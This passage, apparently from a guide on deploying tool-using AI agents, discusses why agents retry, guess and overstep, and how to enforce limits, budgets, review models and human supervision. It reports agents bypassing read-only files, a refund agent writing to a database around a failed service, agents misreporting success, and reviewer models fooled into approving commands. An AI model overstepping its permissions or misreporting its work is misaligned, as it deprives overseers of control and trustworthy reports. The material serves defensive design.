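Results from larger models suggest that copying usually isn't the main influence. Woo and colleagues found that most of their models with 7 to 35 billion parameters repeated a call too rarely after a transient error. This also counts against the reward explanation, since a retry with no penalty should always look worthwhile. These models may have had little training on tools that fail. But Kimi K2.5, which is far larger, mostly repeated identical calls after losing its connection in ImpasseBench. Size alone evidently doesn't prevent loops, although an agent without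 a connection has few better calls to make.

The remedy may not carry over either. When Woo and colleagues replaced a failed call with a note, Llama-3.3-70B nearly always kept calling tools after errors it couldn't fix.

Copying also can't explain most workarounds. The refund agent hadn't used `run_sql` before step 5, so there was no earlier call to copy.

### Learning by trial

An agent new to the shop can't know whether the order service will be back in a minute or whether anyone minds direct changes to the database. Trying something is often the quickest way to find out. In the Berkeley study, expert hints reduced an agent's exploratory queries, which gives this explanation some experimental support.

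An agent may also need to start a task to discover what information is missing. Trinh and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 database tasks with gaps in the instructions, such as a request to count "quick" pit stops that didn't define "quick". With access to the database, the model asked about 61% of the gaps. With only the task description and a simulated colleague, it asked about 11%. A model that has to decide before it starts whether it needs help will therefore miss most of the reasons to ask.

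But missing knowledge doesn't explain why agents guess when they could ask. With all the information supplied, the four models in this test solved 86–91% of the database tasks within three attempts. When they had to ask for missing facts, they solved only 5–39%, even though one well-chosen question was enough to get each fact. On programming tasks, their success rate fell from 67–85% to 1–9%.

Some agents recognise that they are stuck and submit an answer anyway. A language model that classified the failures found that, in 45% of the cases where Claude's answer didn't match what the user wanted, Claude had acknowledged in its reasoning that it was stuck. More information about the system wouldn't prevent this kind of failure.

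Models also misjudge what they already know. Zeng and colleagues had Qwen3-8B solve each mathematics problem 1,024 times without tools. When given a tool, it still averaged 2.2 rounds of tool calls on the problems it had nearly always solved without one. The researchers then trained models on pairs of correct solutions, marking the one with fewer calls as better. This cut calls by 22.7% in Qwen3-8B and 82.8% in a 32-billion-parameter model, and accuracy rose slightly. Some tool calls that seem to show a lack of knowledge therefore come from habit, which training can change.

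### Guessing where the limits are

In the clearest experiment on unstated limits, by Lim and Neo, adding a one-sentence rule stopped two of three models from bypassing read-only files. Only the instructions changed, so the missing rule was evidently part of the cause for those two models.

The transcripts also show models guessing what the user wants. In some sessions, users only asked questions. When one user asked how feasible a change was, DeepSeek V4 Pro replied that it was fully feasible and already in place. Kimi K3 considered whether a question about software builds "might be inviting a solution" and then edited the file.

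Unstated limits force a model to guess, but they don't explain why it so often guesses in favour of acting. A model that was merely unsure should sometimes hold back too much as well. *AgentAbstain* (2026) tested 17 leading models on 263 paired tasks and found that they systematically favoured acting. Even the best model handled only 59.5% of the pairs correctly. The ability to hold back was largely independent of the ability to solve tasks, so progress at solving tasks may not fix the problem. These results fit the reward explanation, but they are correlations across finished models and don't show what caused the preference for acting.

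Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) states that the model may make unexpected decisions when it meets a minor problem or an unclear request because its training emphasised long, difficult tasks. Moonshot reports no comparison with a version trained differently, so the link is a conjecture, and Lim and Neo also call it speculation. Their results support it only partly, because each of their three models overstepped most in a different situation. OpenAI's explanation, that GPT-5.6 Sol treats actions as allowed unless someone has prohibited them, is closer to a description of the behaviour than a cause.

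Moonshot AI advises developers who need firm boundaries to write more explicit restrictions into the instructions. This is sensible whatever causes the behavior, although an explicit rule didn't always stop Kimi.

### Is the harness at fault?

Gumaan concludes that the harness causes the repetition problem, because it shows the model the failed call again. Others have also changed behaviour without retraining the model, by adding a tool for requesting help or by moving an error message. Behaviour also depends on the situation. On Lim and Neo's ten-point scale for overstepping, changing the situation moved a model's average by 0.47 to 0.67 points, while models in the same situation differed by at most 0.43.

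But if a change to the harness fixes a problem, that doesn't prove the harness caused it. A step limit, for example, ends a loop even if the model started it. When Chen and colleagues gave eight models the same harness and obstacles, some almost never ran out of steps and others nearly always did. Those differences must come from the models, or from how well each model suits that harness.

Trinh and colleagues go further and argue that each model family fails in a stable pattern across both kinds of task. Their figures are less consistent than this suggests. In database tasks, 54.3% of Claude's questions were relevant, but in programming only 26.3% were.

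Behavior caused by a mismatch between model and harness can also be mistaken for the model's disposition. Moonshot AI warns that Kimi K3's output may become highly unstable if the harness doesn't pass all of the model's earlier reasoning back to it, or if Kimi takes over a session that another model began. Other models had begun Lim and Neo's sessions, so the setup may explain some of Kimi's overstepping in them.

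The shop can't retrain the model, but it can change the harness, tools and instructions. It should repeat its tests whenever it switches models, because a setup that kept one model within its limits may not do so for the next.

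## Which limits should the system enforce?

The shop could tell the refund agent to use `run_sql` only for reading. If it instead gave the tool a read-only account, the agent's direct write to the order database in step 5 would fail regardless of the model's output.

An instruction to the model is a stated limit, which works only if the model understands and follows it. In Lim and Neo's test, a one-sentence instruction stopped two out of three models. A read-only account is an enforced limit, because a program outside the model refuses any attempt to write data.

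### What each layer can check

Designers can explain what a limit is for only in the instructions, and a model needs to know this in cases such as the 60-euro refund split in two.

The harness has the customer's letter and every tool call, so it can check that a refund goes to the order the letter is about, but not whether the lamp is broken. The payment service doesn't have the letter, but it can add up the earlier refunds in its records. The operating system handles only processes, files and network addresses, so it can't distinguish a connection that carries a refund from one that carries somebody's home address.

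Each limit belongs in a layer that has the information needed to check it. AWS's *Getting started with Policy in AgentCore*, a tutorial from Amazon's cloud business, puts a refund limit in a gateway, a program between the agent and its tools. The gateway denies any action that no rule permits. One rule permits refunds below $1,000, so the gateway allows a $500 refund and blocks a $2,000 one. But the rule checks one call at a time, so a cap on the total refunded for an order has to be enforced in a layer that has a record of earlier refunds.

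*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) points out that other information can help with a decision without giving anyone permission. If the customer writes that the manager has already agreed to 60 euros, the harness can pass this claim on to the manager but shouldn't raise the limit.

Some harnesses use a second model to judge what an action is for. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one that reviews risky tool calls before they run. This reviewer reads the user's messages and the agent's calls but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence its decision. It wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 calls from Anthropic's staff. It let through 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted, mostly because it identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. A fixed rule is more predictable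 when the limit can be written as a number or a list of names.

### Least privilege

Security engineers have long followed the principle of least privilege, which gives a program only the access its task needs. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* divides it into five levels for agents. In the shop they would work like this:

- **Tools:** the refund agent has no `run_sql` at all, or only a read-only version.
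- **Steps:** it can call `refund_payment` only after it has found an order.
- **Arguments:** it can refund only the payment that belongs to that order.
- **Data:** `find_order` leaves out the customer's other purchases.
- **Delegation:** if it hands part of the job to a second agent, that agent gets no more access than its part needs.

This is harder for agents than for ordinary programs. According to *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025), an agent typically has access to all its tools all the time, often no developer writes a policy for the task, and the user who requests it may know little about security. This is easier for the shop because it handles the same few kinds of request every day, so a developer can write the rules once.

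Scoped credentials are one way to enforce least privilege. A credential is a key or token that a program presents to a service, and its scopes are the actions it allows. The harness could request a new credential for each complaint. The one for a complaint about order 4417 would expire after ten minutes and allow one refund on that order. If the model then tried to refund a different order by mistake, the service would reject the call. The Model Context Protocol (2026) recommends that a server name the required scopes when it rejects a request, so that the calling program doesn't request more access than it needs.

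### Permissions in AC4A

*AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) attaches permissions to data instead of tools. A permission pairs a resource with an action, such as "June 2026 in the calendar" with "read". Resources form a tree, so permission for a year covers all its months.

When the agent makes a call, a function written by the application's developer works out which permissions the call needs. AC4A allows the call only if the user has granted all of them. An agent that only has read access to June in a calendar can't read July or add an event in June. The same permissions apply in a browser, where AC4A covers the forbidden parts of a page before the agent sees it.

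AC4A treats denials as normal and offers four ways to handle them:

- **Ask:** the agent asks the user for the missing permission.
- **Skip:** the agent suggests a way to do without the resource, or asks how to proceed.
- **Infer:** a language model works out which permission is missing, and the user decides whether to grant it.
- **YOLO:** a language model works out the permission and grants it without asking, and the agent tries again.

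Sharma and Grossman say that YOLO mode isn't secure and is suitable only for experiments or where a log is enough. AC4A sets the mode in the agent's instructions, so a model may not follow it. This matters less in the other three modes, because the block remains until the user grants permission.

In the demonstration, an agent had to book a flight using Outlook's calendar, Expedia and a payment wallet. AC4A blocked the booking until the user allowed it, and then stopped the agent from reading the credit card. The researchers triggered the forbidden requests themselves, so the demonstration shows that the blocks work, but not how often they are needed or how much they hinder agents' work.

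Unlike the AWS rule, AC4A can't yet restrict actions by amount, so a shop couldn't use it to allow only refunds below 50 euros. AC4A's permissions also last until somebody removes them, so an agent that may change one event on a date could later delete another. *APPA* (2026) avoids this by tying an approval to one exact call. Somebody has to keep AC4A's map of each website up to date, which Sharma and Grossman consider the biggest practical problem. Anything on a page that the map leaves out stays visible.

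### What strict settings cost

An isolated environment limits the damage from any command, including ones nobody thought to forbid. It restricts which files the agent can change, which network addresses it can reach and which administrative rights it has. *Permission Denied* measures how these restrictions affect an agent's work.

The study ran 12 models, each in a harness such as Claude Code or Codex, on the 89 command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1. In the open setting, the agent was an administrator with full access to files and the internet. In the middle setting, it was an ordinary user. The strict setting also made all files read-only outside a small workspace, limited the network to 205 approved domains and blocked every way of regaining administrator rights. The researchers based these restrictions on a catalogue of security controls from NIST, the American standards institute.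 Every agent tried every task three times in each setting. The agents learned of the restrictions only through ordinary system errors.

All 12 models did worse and cost more in the strict setting, but the amounts varied widely. Grok 4.5's success rate fell by only 7.1 percentage points, while its cost rose by 167%. Claude Sonnet 5's success rate fell by 18.3 points and its cost rose by 21%. Small differences between models mean little because each task was attempted only three times.

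Seven of the tasks were impossible in the strict setting, for example because they required installing a program in a protected folder. Excluding those tasks, the losses ranged from 2.4 points for Grok to 13.5 for Sonnet. The table shows how runs ended on the other 82 tasks.

| Outcome | Open | Ordinary user | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 72.5% | 66.9% | 65.1% |
| Ran out of time | 12.0% | 14.5% | 16.4% |
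| Wrong solution | 12.8% | 15.5% | 15.5% |
| Stopped early | 2.4% | 2.6% | 2.7% |

Most of the drop came from taking away administrator rights. The network and file restrictions together accounted for less than two further points. Agents hardly ever gave up sooner, and instead kept working until time ran out or handed in something that failed the test.

The researchers also ran GPT-5.6 Luna 100 times per setting on two tasks. On a task that involved building a compiler, it succeeded 84% of the time in the strict setting, about as often as in the open one, but the median cost nearly tripled. On the other task, success fell from 90% to 29% and the cost tripled. Almost all the extra cost came from permitted detours, such as building a tool from source code because the agent couldn't install it.

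#### A third of trials ran into a block

In the strict setting, 675 of 2,051 trials recorded at least one denied action. The count leaves out trials with incomplete logs.

| Restriction | Trials that met it | Average denials in those trials |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 500 | 10.5 |
| Administrator rights | 283 | 1.4 |
| Read-only files | 158 | 1.0 |

About 62% of the network denials were for repeat attempts to reach a destination after an earlier refusal. Some of these attempts were automatic retries by installation programs, but the logs don't show which. Agents never repeated an action after an error that looked final, such as "read-only file system".

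A blocked website returned only the code 403, with no reason and no alternative. In one task that required packages for the statistics language R, the usual download site refused requests in 31 of 36 trials. The agents then tried other sites until they found an approved one that had the packages. A list of approved sources would have saved them the search, but the study didn't test restrictions that were explained to the agents. Its figures therefore combine the effect of the limits with the effect of not telling the agents about them.

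### What a denial should say

Like other error messages, a denial should include the permitted next step, so the agent has less reason to try things the owner wouldn't want.

*LEANGUARD* (2026) tested five models whose tool calls had to satisfy formal rules. When denials explained which requirement was missing, such as a confirmation from the user, the number of blocked calls fell from 983 to 719. Agents met the requirement and repeated the call successfully after 9.1% of denied actions, up from 5.5%. Task success rose from 68.9% to 70.9%, which could be chance.

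*MetaPermit* (2026) compared an explained denial, a generic denial and no message in 70 cases where an attacker was trying to misuse the agent. With the explanation, the agent completed the user's task after 50% of denials, the highest rate of the three, and ran into fewer repeated denials. None of the attacks succeeded, so the explanation apparently didn't reveal anything useful to the attacker. The test used only one model.

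*APPA* goes further and lists every route the policy still allows, so that the agent or a person can choose one. The example in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) explains why an email is blocked and suggests not sending email to external addresses, but the agent still has to work out what to do instead.

An error message that explains the problem isn't always enough to make a model correct its request. *What Stops a Small Language Model From Driving a Database Agent* (2026) describes a model that sent the same malformed request four times, even though the refusal named the missing fields. Most of the helpful changes made the server accept more kinds of request.

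Large models can ignore a refusal too. *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) used a search tool that refused questions it couldn't answer and explained why. With this tool, three agents, including Claude Haiku 4.5, declined to answer in 83.7% of cases, up from 24.4%. For Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, the rate rose only from 1.4% to 3.2%. An instruction in the prompt worked better for them, raising it to 17.3%. The agents could still write an answer without the tool, so its refusal was only advice. When the payment service refuses a refund, no money moves even if the model ignores the refusal, though the model may keep asking.

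### Budgets and circuit breakers

A budget can cap a run's steps, time, tool calls and spending, as well as its retries. *Token Budgets* (2026) lists 63 confirmed cases from 2023 to 2026 in which agents in real use overran their budgets, each backed by a public bug report or code change. The list doesn't show how common such cases are.

In *Don't Regenerate, Debug* (2026), an agent that repairs programs for AI chips is limited to 240 turns per session, 600 turns per task and five rounds of repair, and it also has a time limit. Build errors can use only three of the five rounds, which leaves at least two for other errors. The harness keeps all the counts in a permanent log, so a crash doesn't reset them and the agent can't negotiate them. It counts turns instead of money so that the limits stay the same when the price or the model changes.

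A circuit breaker stops a run, or blocks a tool, after repeated failures. For example, Claude Code's auto mode stops the model after three denials in a row or 20 in a session, then turns to the user, or ends the process if no user is present.

An agent can get stuck without causing any errors. *Understanding Tool-Mediated Interaction Failures in Agentic GUI Software* (2026) describes an agent that opened a menu and then took a screenshot, which closed the menu. Every call worked, but the agent repeated these two steps indefinitely. The breaker therefore needs to check whether anything has changed since the last few attempts, as well as count errors. *Bounded Loops* (2026) includes such a check along with a cap on attempts.

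*Bounded Loops* also records how a run ended: done, out of budget, waiting for approval, stopped by the kill switch, or unable to check the result. Only "done" indicates anything about the quality of the work. If the shop's log recorded just "finished", a manager couldn't tell a completed refund from one that stopped because the agent ran out of calls.

A budget can also stop a run partway through a task. If the refund agent reaches its cap after step 2, the customer has the money but the order record doesn't show it. The harness should block new refunds at the cap but allow enough further calls to record a refund already paid and tell the staff. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), a survey of agents that run computer networks, similarly treats a budget as the point where an agent must stop, escalate or roll back.

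### Limits for the refund agent

The numbers in the table are examples. The responses assume that the shop has added the `notify_staff` tool.

| Action | Limit | Enforcing layer | Response on denial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund a payment | 50 euros in total per order | Payment service | "Nothing paid. Ask for approval with `notify_staff`." |
| Query the database | Read-only account | Database | "This account can only read. Use `record_refund` for refunds." |
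| Send an email | Only to the customer of the open order | Harness | "Not sent. For other recipients, use `notify_staff`." |
| Connect to the network | Only the shop's own services, the payment provider and the mail server | Operating system | "Blocked. These services are available:" and the list |
| Repeat a failed call | Three failures in a row | Harness | "No more attempts in this run. Report what is done and what isn't with `notify_staff`." |
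| Continue the run | 30 calls or ten minutes | Harness | "No new refunds. Record any refund already paid, then use `notify_staff`." |

An operating system or a database usually returns only a short error code, so the harness has to add the rest of the message.

With these limits, the agent would hand the refund request for the 60-euro lamp over to the staff before paying anything. For a 40-euro lamp, it would pay the refund, fail three times to record it, and tell the staff that the customer has the money but the record is missing.

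### How tight should the limits be?

Tight limits stop legitimate work as well as mistakes. The review model in Claude Code has a fast first stage that wrongly blocks 8.5% of harmless calls, and a slower second stage that reduces this to 0.4%. If 50 calls in a run go through review and the errors are independent, about 18% of runs contain at least one wrongful denial at the 0.4% rate, compared with about 99% at 8.5%. Anthropic lets the agent continue after a denial, so after most wrongful denials the agent only has to make another attempt.

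A tight budget can make an agent seem less capable than it is. In *ToolBottleneckBench* (2026), most failed runs ended because they hit a limit set by the harness. With longer lists of tools, more runs exceeded the cap on the model's output, almost always before the first tool call. Runs under the strict setting in *Permission Denied* also took more time, so an owner who tightens permissions may have to raise the time limit.

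People also loosen limits that get in their way. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that in June 2026 nearly half of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some commands run without approval. About 5% allowed any command, and another 43% allowed a whole programming language such as Python, which Anthropic considers nearly the same. Under such rules, what runs depends almost entirely on the model's own judgement. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* therefore recommends measuring false denials and the burden on users as well as the attacks prevented.

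An owner can predict many of the failures a limit will cause before enforcing it. *Permission Denied* replayed each task's standard solution in the strict setting without an agent. The solution no longer worked for 32 of the 82 possible tasks, and those 32 accounted for 83.5% of the additional failures. The shop could likewise use its traces to run last month's correct refunds through the proposed limits and look at every call they would block. If the 50-euro limit would stop a third of those refunds, the manager can raise it or expect that many tickets.

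## How should people supervise long runs?

The shop's manager could also approve every call the refund agent makes. The refund for the lamp took six calls, so a hundred similar complaints a day would produce 600 approval requests, nearly all for harmless calls. A programming agent would ask far more often, because a single session can contain dozens of calls.

### Why people stop reading the requests

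Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests. A careful person would also approve nearly everything if nearly every command was safe, so this rate doesn't prove that users are careless. A better test used 1,053 paid professional testers, who weren't told what the study was measuring. Partway through each session, one request showed a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

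The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had little to lose. Anthropic also published the result to justify replacing manual approval. Developers protecting their own data may do better than 13.6%, but the decline over a session probably affects them too.

Reviewers of finished code show a similar pattern. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) analysed 11,429 reviews by 400 people who repeatedly checked agents' code. As they gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote 22% fewer comments on individual lines. The code changes hadn't become smaller, and the approval rate for human-written code fell in the same projects.

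Knowing about the risks doesn't seem to make developers check an agent's actions more closely. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use programming agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one kind of action without looking closely. Developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem with agents were more likely to do this than those who hadn't (70% against 43%). The developers reported their own habits, and the sample isn't representative.

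Many approval requests are also hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files, and user review played a part in 105 of them. In 80 reports the user had turned approval off, and in 31 the request showed a command but not its effect on the files. A request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run anything in that script.

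*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) uses a model of a tiring reviewer to argue that sending more actions to a person can make a system less safe. The testers' results roughly illustrate how. Suppose a filter misses half of the dangerous calls but sends the manager so few requests that her catch rate stays at 17%. She then stops 8.5% of all dangerous calls. If she reviews every call and her catch rate drops to 5%, she stops fewer.

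### Four alternatives

| Form of supervision | What a person can catch | What the person can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Approving a plan | A wrong goal or a poor method | A wrong argument, or a later change of plan |
| Approving only risky actions | A large refund, an email to a stranger | Harm from calls that nobody classed as risky |
| Watching and interrupting | An agent heading in the wrong direction | Anything that happens quickly or while the person is away |
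| Reviewing the result | A missing or wrong outcome | Harm already done, and changes outside the result |

People seem to read plans more closely than single requests. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users reject 39% of plans, compared with 3% of permission requests. Some of these rejections may be requests for changes. But as *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out, a person who approves a high-level plan can't catch an error in a call's arguments. The refund agent's plan might be "find the order, refund it, record the refund, write to the customer". The manager would approve this plan, which doesn't mention `run_sql`. The harness should therefore ask for approval again before the agent uses a tool that the plan didn't include.

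#### Asking only about risky actions

*PegasusAI Studio* (2026), a system for running scientific computations, lets its agents read anything and edit files in the user's project without asking. They must ask before writing elsewhere in the user's home directory, partly because an agent could otherwise change its own permission settings. They also need approval to start a computation.

An approval request should come before the action and leave the person a real choice. If the agent has already sent the email, the request is only a notification. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes an Amazon service where the person can change a proposed action or confirm it. The shop's manager could then lower a refund from 60 euros to 30 if the customer wants to keep the lamp. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), based on interviews with software practitioners,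 suggests that requests should also show whether the action can be undone. It warns against treating repeated approvals as a preference, because people may be tired or in a hurry. A harness that learned from such approvals would gradually stop asking about actions that people had been approving without reading the requests.

#### A second model as the reviewer

A second model can review an agent's risky actions and leave only a few for people. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this for Codex. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions from the company's own use, 9,280 stayed inside the agent's isolated environment and needed no approval. Under manual approval, users would have had to answer requests for the other 720. The reviewer approved 713 of them and denied seven. The agent found a safer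 route after four denials and asked the user after the other three.

The reviewer denied the agent's action in 90.3% of invented cases where the agent went too far. But testers found ways to mislead it into approving commands, and it never examines actions inside the isolated environment. Trębacz and colleagues therefore say it doesn't guarantee security.

Anthropic's automatic reviewer blocked 89% of the commands in the test with 1,053 people. Those commands were clearly dangerous, though, and the reviewer had missed 17% of real oversteps in Anthropic's earlier test. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety system had already flagged, serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automatic review. Users chose the mode themselves, so differences in their work may explain part of the gap. Anthropic still recommends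 that people check high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

A reviewer that can't see the whole run also misses some ordinary mistakes. Anthropic hides tool results from its reviewer so that instructions planted in them can't influence it. In the shop, such a reviewer would see a refund for `pay_88` but not the `find_order` result that contained this ID. It couldn't tell whether the payment belonged to the customer who complained, but a fixed check in the harness could.

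### How people supervise Claude Code

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) reported how much freedom people give its models. The study used interactive Claude Code sessions and a sample of 998,481 tool calls from customers' own software, which uses the models through Anthropic's public API. A "turn" in the study runs from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted, so it can include many tool calls.

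| Measure | Result | Data |
|---|---|---|
| Median turn | About 45 seconds | Claude Code |
| 99.9th percentile turn | From under 25 to over 45 minutes in about three months | Claude Code |
| Sessions with full automatic approval | About 20% for new users, over 40% for experienced users | Claude Code |
| Turns the user interrupted | 5% for new users, about 9% for experienced users | Claude Code |
| Calls with at least one apparent safeguard | 80% | Public API |
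| Calls with a person apparently involved | 73% | Public API |
| Apparently irreversible actions | 0.8% | Public API |

The 99.9th percentile of turn length, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, grew steadily from late September 2025 to early January 2026, without jumps when new models appeared, and fell somewhat after mid-January. The median hardly moved. Anthropic concludes that models could already work more independently than users let them, and that habits and products changed along with the models' ability.

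The rate of automatic approval passes 40% by about 750 sessions, where new users are those with fewer than 50. Anthropic interprets the rise in both automatic approval and interruptions as a shift from checking each action to watching the run. That is plausible, but interruptions would rise even if people watched no more closely, because someone who has turned off approval requests can only stop the agent by interrupting it. Experienced users may also interrupt more because they take on harder tasks.

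Users most often interrupted Claude to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), or because Claude was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). In another 7% of cases, they already had enough help to continue alone. These reasons suggest that interruptions aren't mainly a sign of danger. Claude most often stopped itself to offer a choice between approaches (35%), and 11% of its stops were to get approval before acting.

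Claude made many of the classifications, including the reasons for stopping, the risk of each action and whether it could be undone. For privacy reasons, the researchers couldn't inspect the underlying data by hand, though they checked the method against internal data where possible. Claude sometimes classified a person as involved when nobody was, so the 73% and 80% are probably too high. The API data contain only separate calls and don't show whether somebody reviewed the result later or whether an apparent payment was part of a test.

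The 0.8% figure covers these API calls, not Claude Code sessions. It is an average over many kinds of work, nearly half of it programming. The refund agent sends an email in every successful run, so at least one of its six calls is irreversible.

At the time of the study, Claude Code asked for approval by default. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), automatic review had become the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan by 12 November. The 20% and 40% figures therefore describe people who had changed a setting, and they can't be compared directly with equivalent figures today.

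### What users correct and reject

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) provides later data that other researchers can examine. It covers almost 18,000 programming sessions, with about two million tool calls, from developers who agreed to publish their logs. About 69% of the data comes from Claude Code. In the Claude Code sessions, the median turn lasted about 20 seconds and the 99.9th percentile was 55 minutes. The developers all work on public projects and chose to record themselves, so these figures don't continue Anthropic's trend.

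The developers interrupted 4.5% of the agent's turns and pushed back after 45.7%, so they did most of their steering after it had stopped. A language model sorted the pushback into corrections of the agent's work, rejections and reports that something had failed. Rates of interruption and pushback were similar whether the agent wrote some of the final code or nearly all of it.

Users also rejected code without writing anything to the agent. Only 59.4% of the code agents produced ended up in saved changes, and users deleted about 30% of it. In the worst-rated sessions, users often interrupted before the agent had delivered anything useful, or the agent did work unrelated to the request.

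Baumann and colleagues found that Claude asked for clarification in only about 3% of turns, less often than users interrupted it. Anthropic had found that Claude asked more often than users interrupted. Baumann and colleagues call the difference surprising and don't explain it. The two studies cover different users and may count different kinds of stops, so neither supports relying on the agent to ask in time.

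In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers said they stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task or taken the wrong direction (65%), chosen a wrong or overcomplicated method (54%), or changed more than requested (51%). Only 34% named a risky or destructive command. An interface designed only to catch dangerous commands would therefore miss the most common reasons for stepping in.

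Users object often, but they don't catch everything. In the code that users accepted in SWE-chat, a scanner found 0.47 new security weaknesses per 1,000 lines when the agent wrote almost all the code, compared with 0.12 when people wrote it. The projects weren't matched, so the agent may not account for the whole difference.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested how well 36 people noticed errors when using an agent for Python tasks. The code was sometimes correct, sometimes failed visibly, and sometimes passed the available checks despite containing a defect. Participants readily noticed the visible failures. They often missed the silent defects while feeling highly confident, either because they made only general checks or because they misread evidence of the defect. Reviewers' confidence is therefore a poor measure of how well they are supervising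 an agent.

### What should a supervisor see?

A full trace contains everything, but few people will read hundreds of calls. In the refund run, before the shop added its limits, a supervisor looking in just before step 5 would need to see this:

| Information | Refund run before step 5 |
|---|---|
| Current goal | Refund order 4417, record the refund, tell the customer |
| Pending side effects | 60 euros paid as `rf_31`, not yet recorded; email not sent |
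| Failed attempts | `record_refund` failed twice, order service unavailable |
| Departure from the plan | The agent wants to write to the database with `run_sql` |
| Who acted | The agent made every call; no person approved any |

With these five lines, the manager can see that she shouldn't simply stop the run, because the customer already has the money. She can instead forbid the database write and have a clerk record the refund later. The harness should fill in the lines from its own log of calls, since an agent that misunderstands its task will also summarise it wrongly. The line for the goal should show the customer's or manager's original words next to the agent's current version, so that the manager can see any change.

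A better display can also create false confidence. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a redesigned view of an agent's work with 12 people. They found errors about 0.65 standard deviations faster. But when they missed an error, they were more confident than people with the other display that the agent was right. Views that emphasised the overall process over the individual steps made this overconfidence worse. The five lines should therefore link to the actual calls and results.

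The last line of the table matters because agents often work through a person's account. *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* (2026) cites a twelve-week study at a financial technology startup that required someone other than the author to approve each code change. For 71 of 263 changes, the only approval came from an agent using the technical lead's account. The log showed these as the lead's approvals, although the lead may never have seen the changes.

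Each log entry should record who requested the action, who approved it and which account carried it out, with separate names for the person, the agent and any reviewing model. The agent's credential must not allow it to approve anything. In Wu and colleagues' survey, only 20% of developers logged or audited their agents' actions.

### Check the final state

If the payment provider's first reply had been lost and the refund agent had paid twice, the agent could still have honestly given the same report, because it would have seen only one success. In Li's experiments, agents nearly always reported success after such duplicates. In the survey, 41% of developers said they often encountered agents that claimed to be finished when parts were missing or broken.

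The shop can check the outcome with a short script that doesn't use the agent's account of events:

- The payment provider lists exactly one refund on `pay_88`, for 60 euros.
- Order 4417 contains that refund's number.
- The mail server accepted one message to the customer's address.
- No other order changed during the run.

If the agent paid a refund twice, the first check fails no matter what the agent wrote. If the agent paid a refund but never recorded it, the second check fails. A refund may still be in a queue when the run ends, so the script should run again that night.

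But the original run passes all four checks, because using `run_sql` to write `rf_31` to the order leaves the same value as `record_refund` would have. If the order service normally also updates the accounts, the shop could add a check for that update. Otherwise, only the trace shows that the agent bypassed the service. The shop therefore needs the trace to judge whether the owner would accept the agent's method, as well as the final state to confirm that the customer got the right amount.

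### Turning traces into alerts and tests

A team can start with the traces of runs that went wrong and write a rule for each pattern of failure. In the shop, the harness could alert the manager when a refund has no entry in the order record after ten minutes, when one order has two refunds, or when the agent tries to change an order with `run_sql`. Another rule could flag a run if its closing message omits failed calls that appear in the log.

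Before switching on an alert rule, the team should run it over a month of old traces and read what it flags. If it flags 40 runs and 38 are fine, the manager will soon stop checking its alerts carefully, as happens with approval requests. Alerts about money or messages should stop the run before the next side effect, while other alerts can go in a daily list.

The same traces can become tests for the next model or prompt. Min and colleagues built a system that automates this. A program searches the traces for a pattern, such as a failed call followed by an identical one, and a cheap model reads only the matching passages to confirm the mistake. The system then cuts the trace just before the mistake and has the model under test write the next response. The grading criteria allow for more than one good answer.

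Where to cut depends on what the team wants to test. Cutting the refund trace after step 4 tests how the agent responds to failure. The agent passes if it waits or calls `notify_staff`, and fails if it writes to the database. Cutting it after step 6 tests the closing report, which should mention the outage and the direct write. People should read the tests before relying on them, because both human reviewers confirmed the intended mistake in only 84% of a sample from the automated system.

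These tests need few resources because they don't execute the agent's actions, but they cover only one response. An agent that correctly waits after step 4 may still pay again ten minutes later. The team should also let the agent complete whole runs in a copy of the shop with a fake payment provider, introduce faults during those runs, and apply the four checks at the end.

The agent should be introduced to real customers in stages. PegasusAI Studio has three settings that suit this: the agent first only proposes actions, then acts but asks for confirmation of risky ones, and finally acts without confirmation. The shop could keep the first setting until the clerks rarely change a proposal, then let the agent pay small refunds while the script checks every one.

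A clean record is limited evidence that an agent is reliable. If one run in a hundred goes wrong, the chance of 300 good runs in a row is still about 5% (0.99³⁰⁰). At a hundred complaints a day, the shop would reach 300 runs in three days. But if the order service stayed up throughout, none of those runs would show whether the agent still writes to the database when the service goes down.
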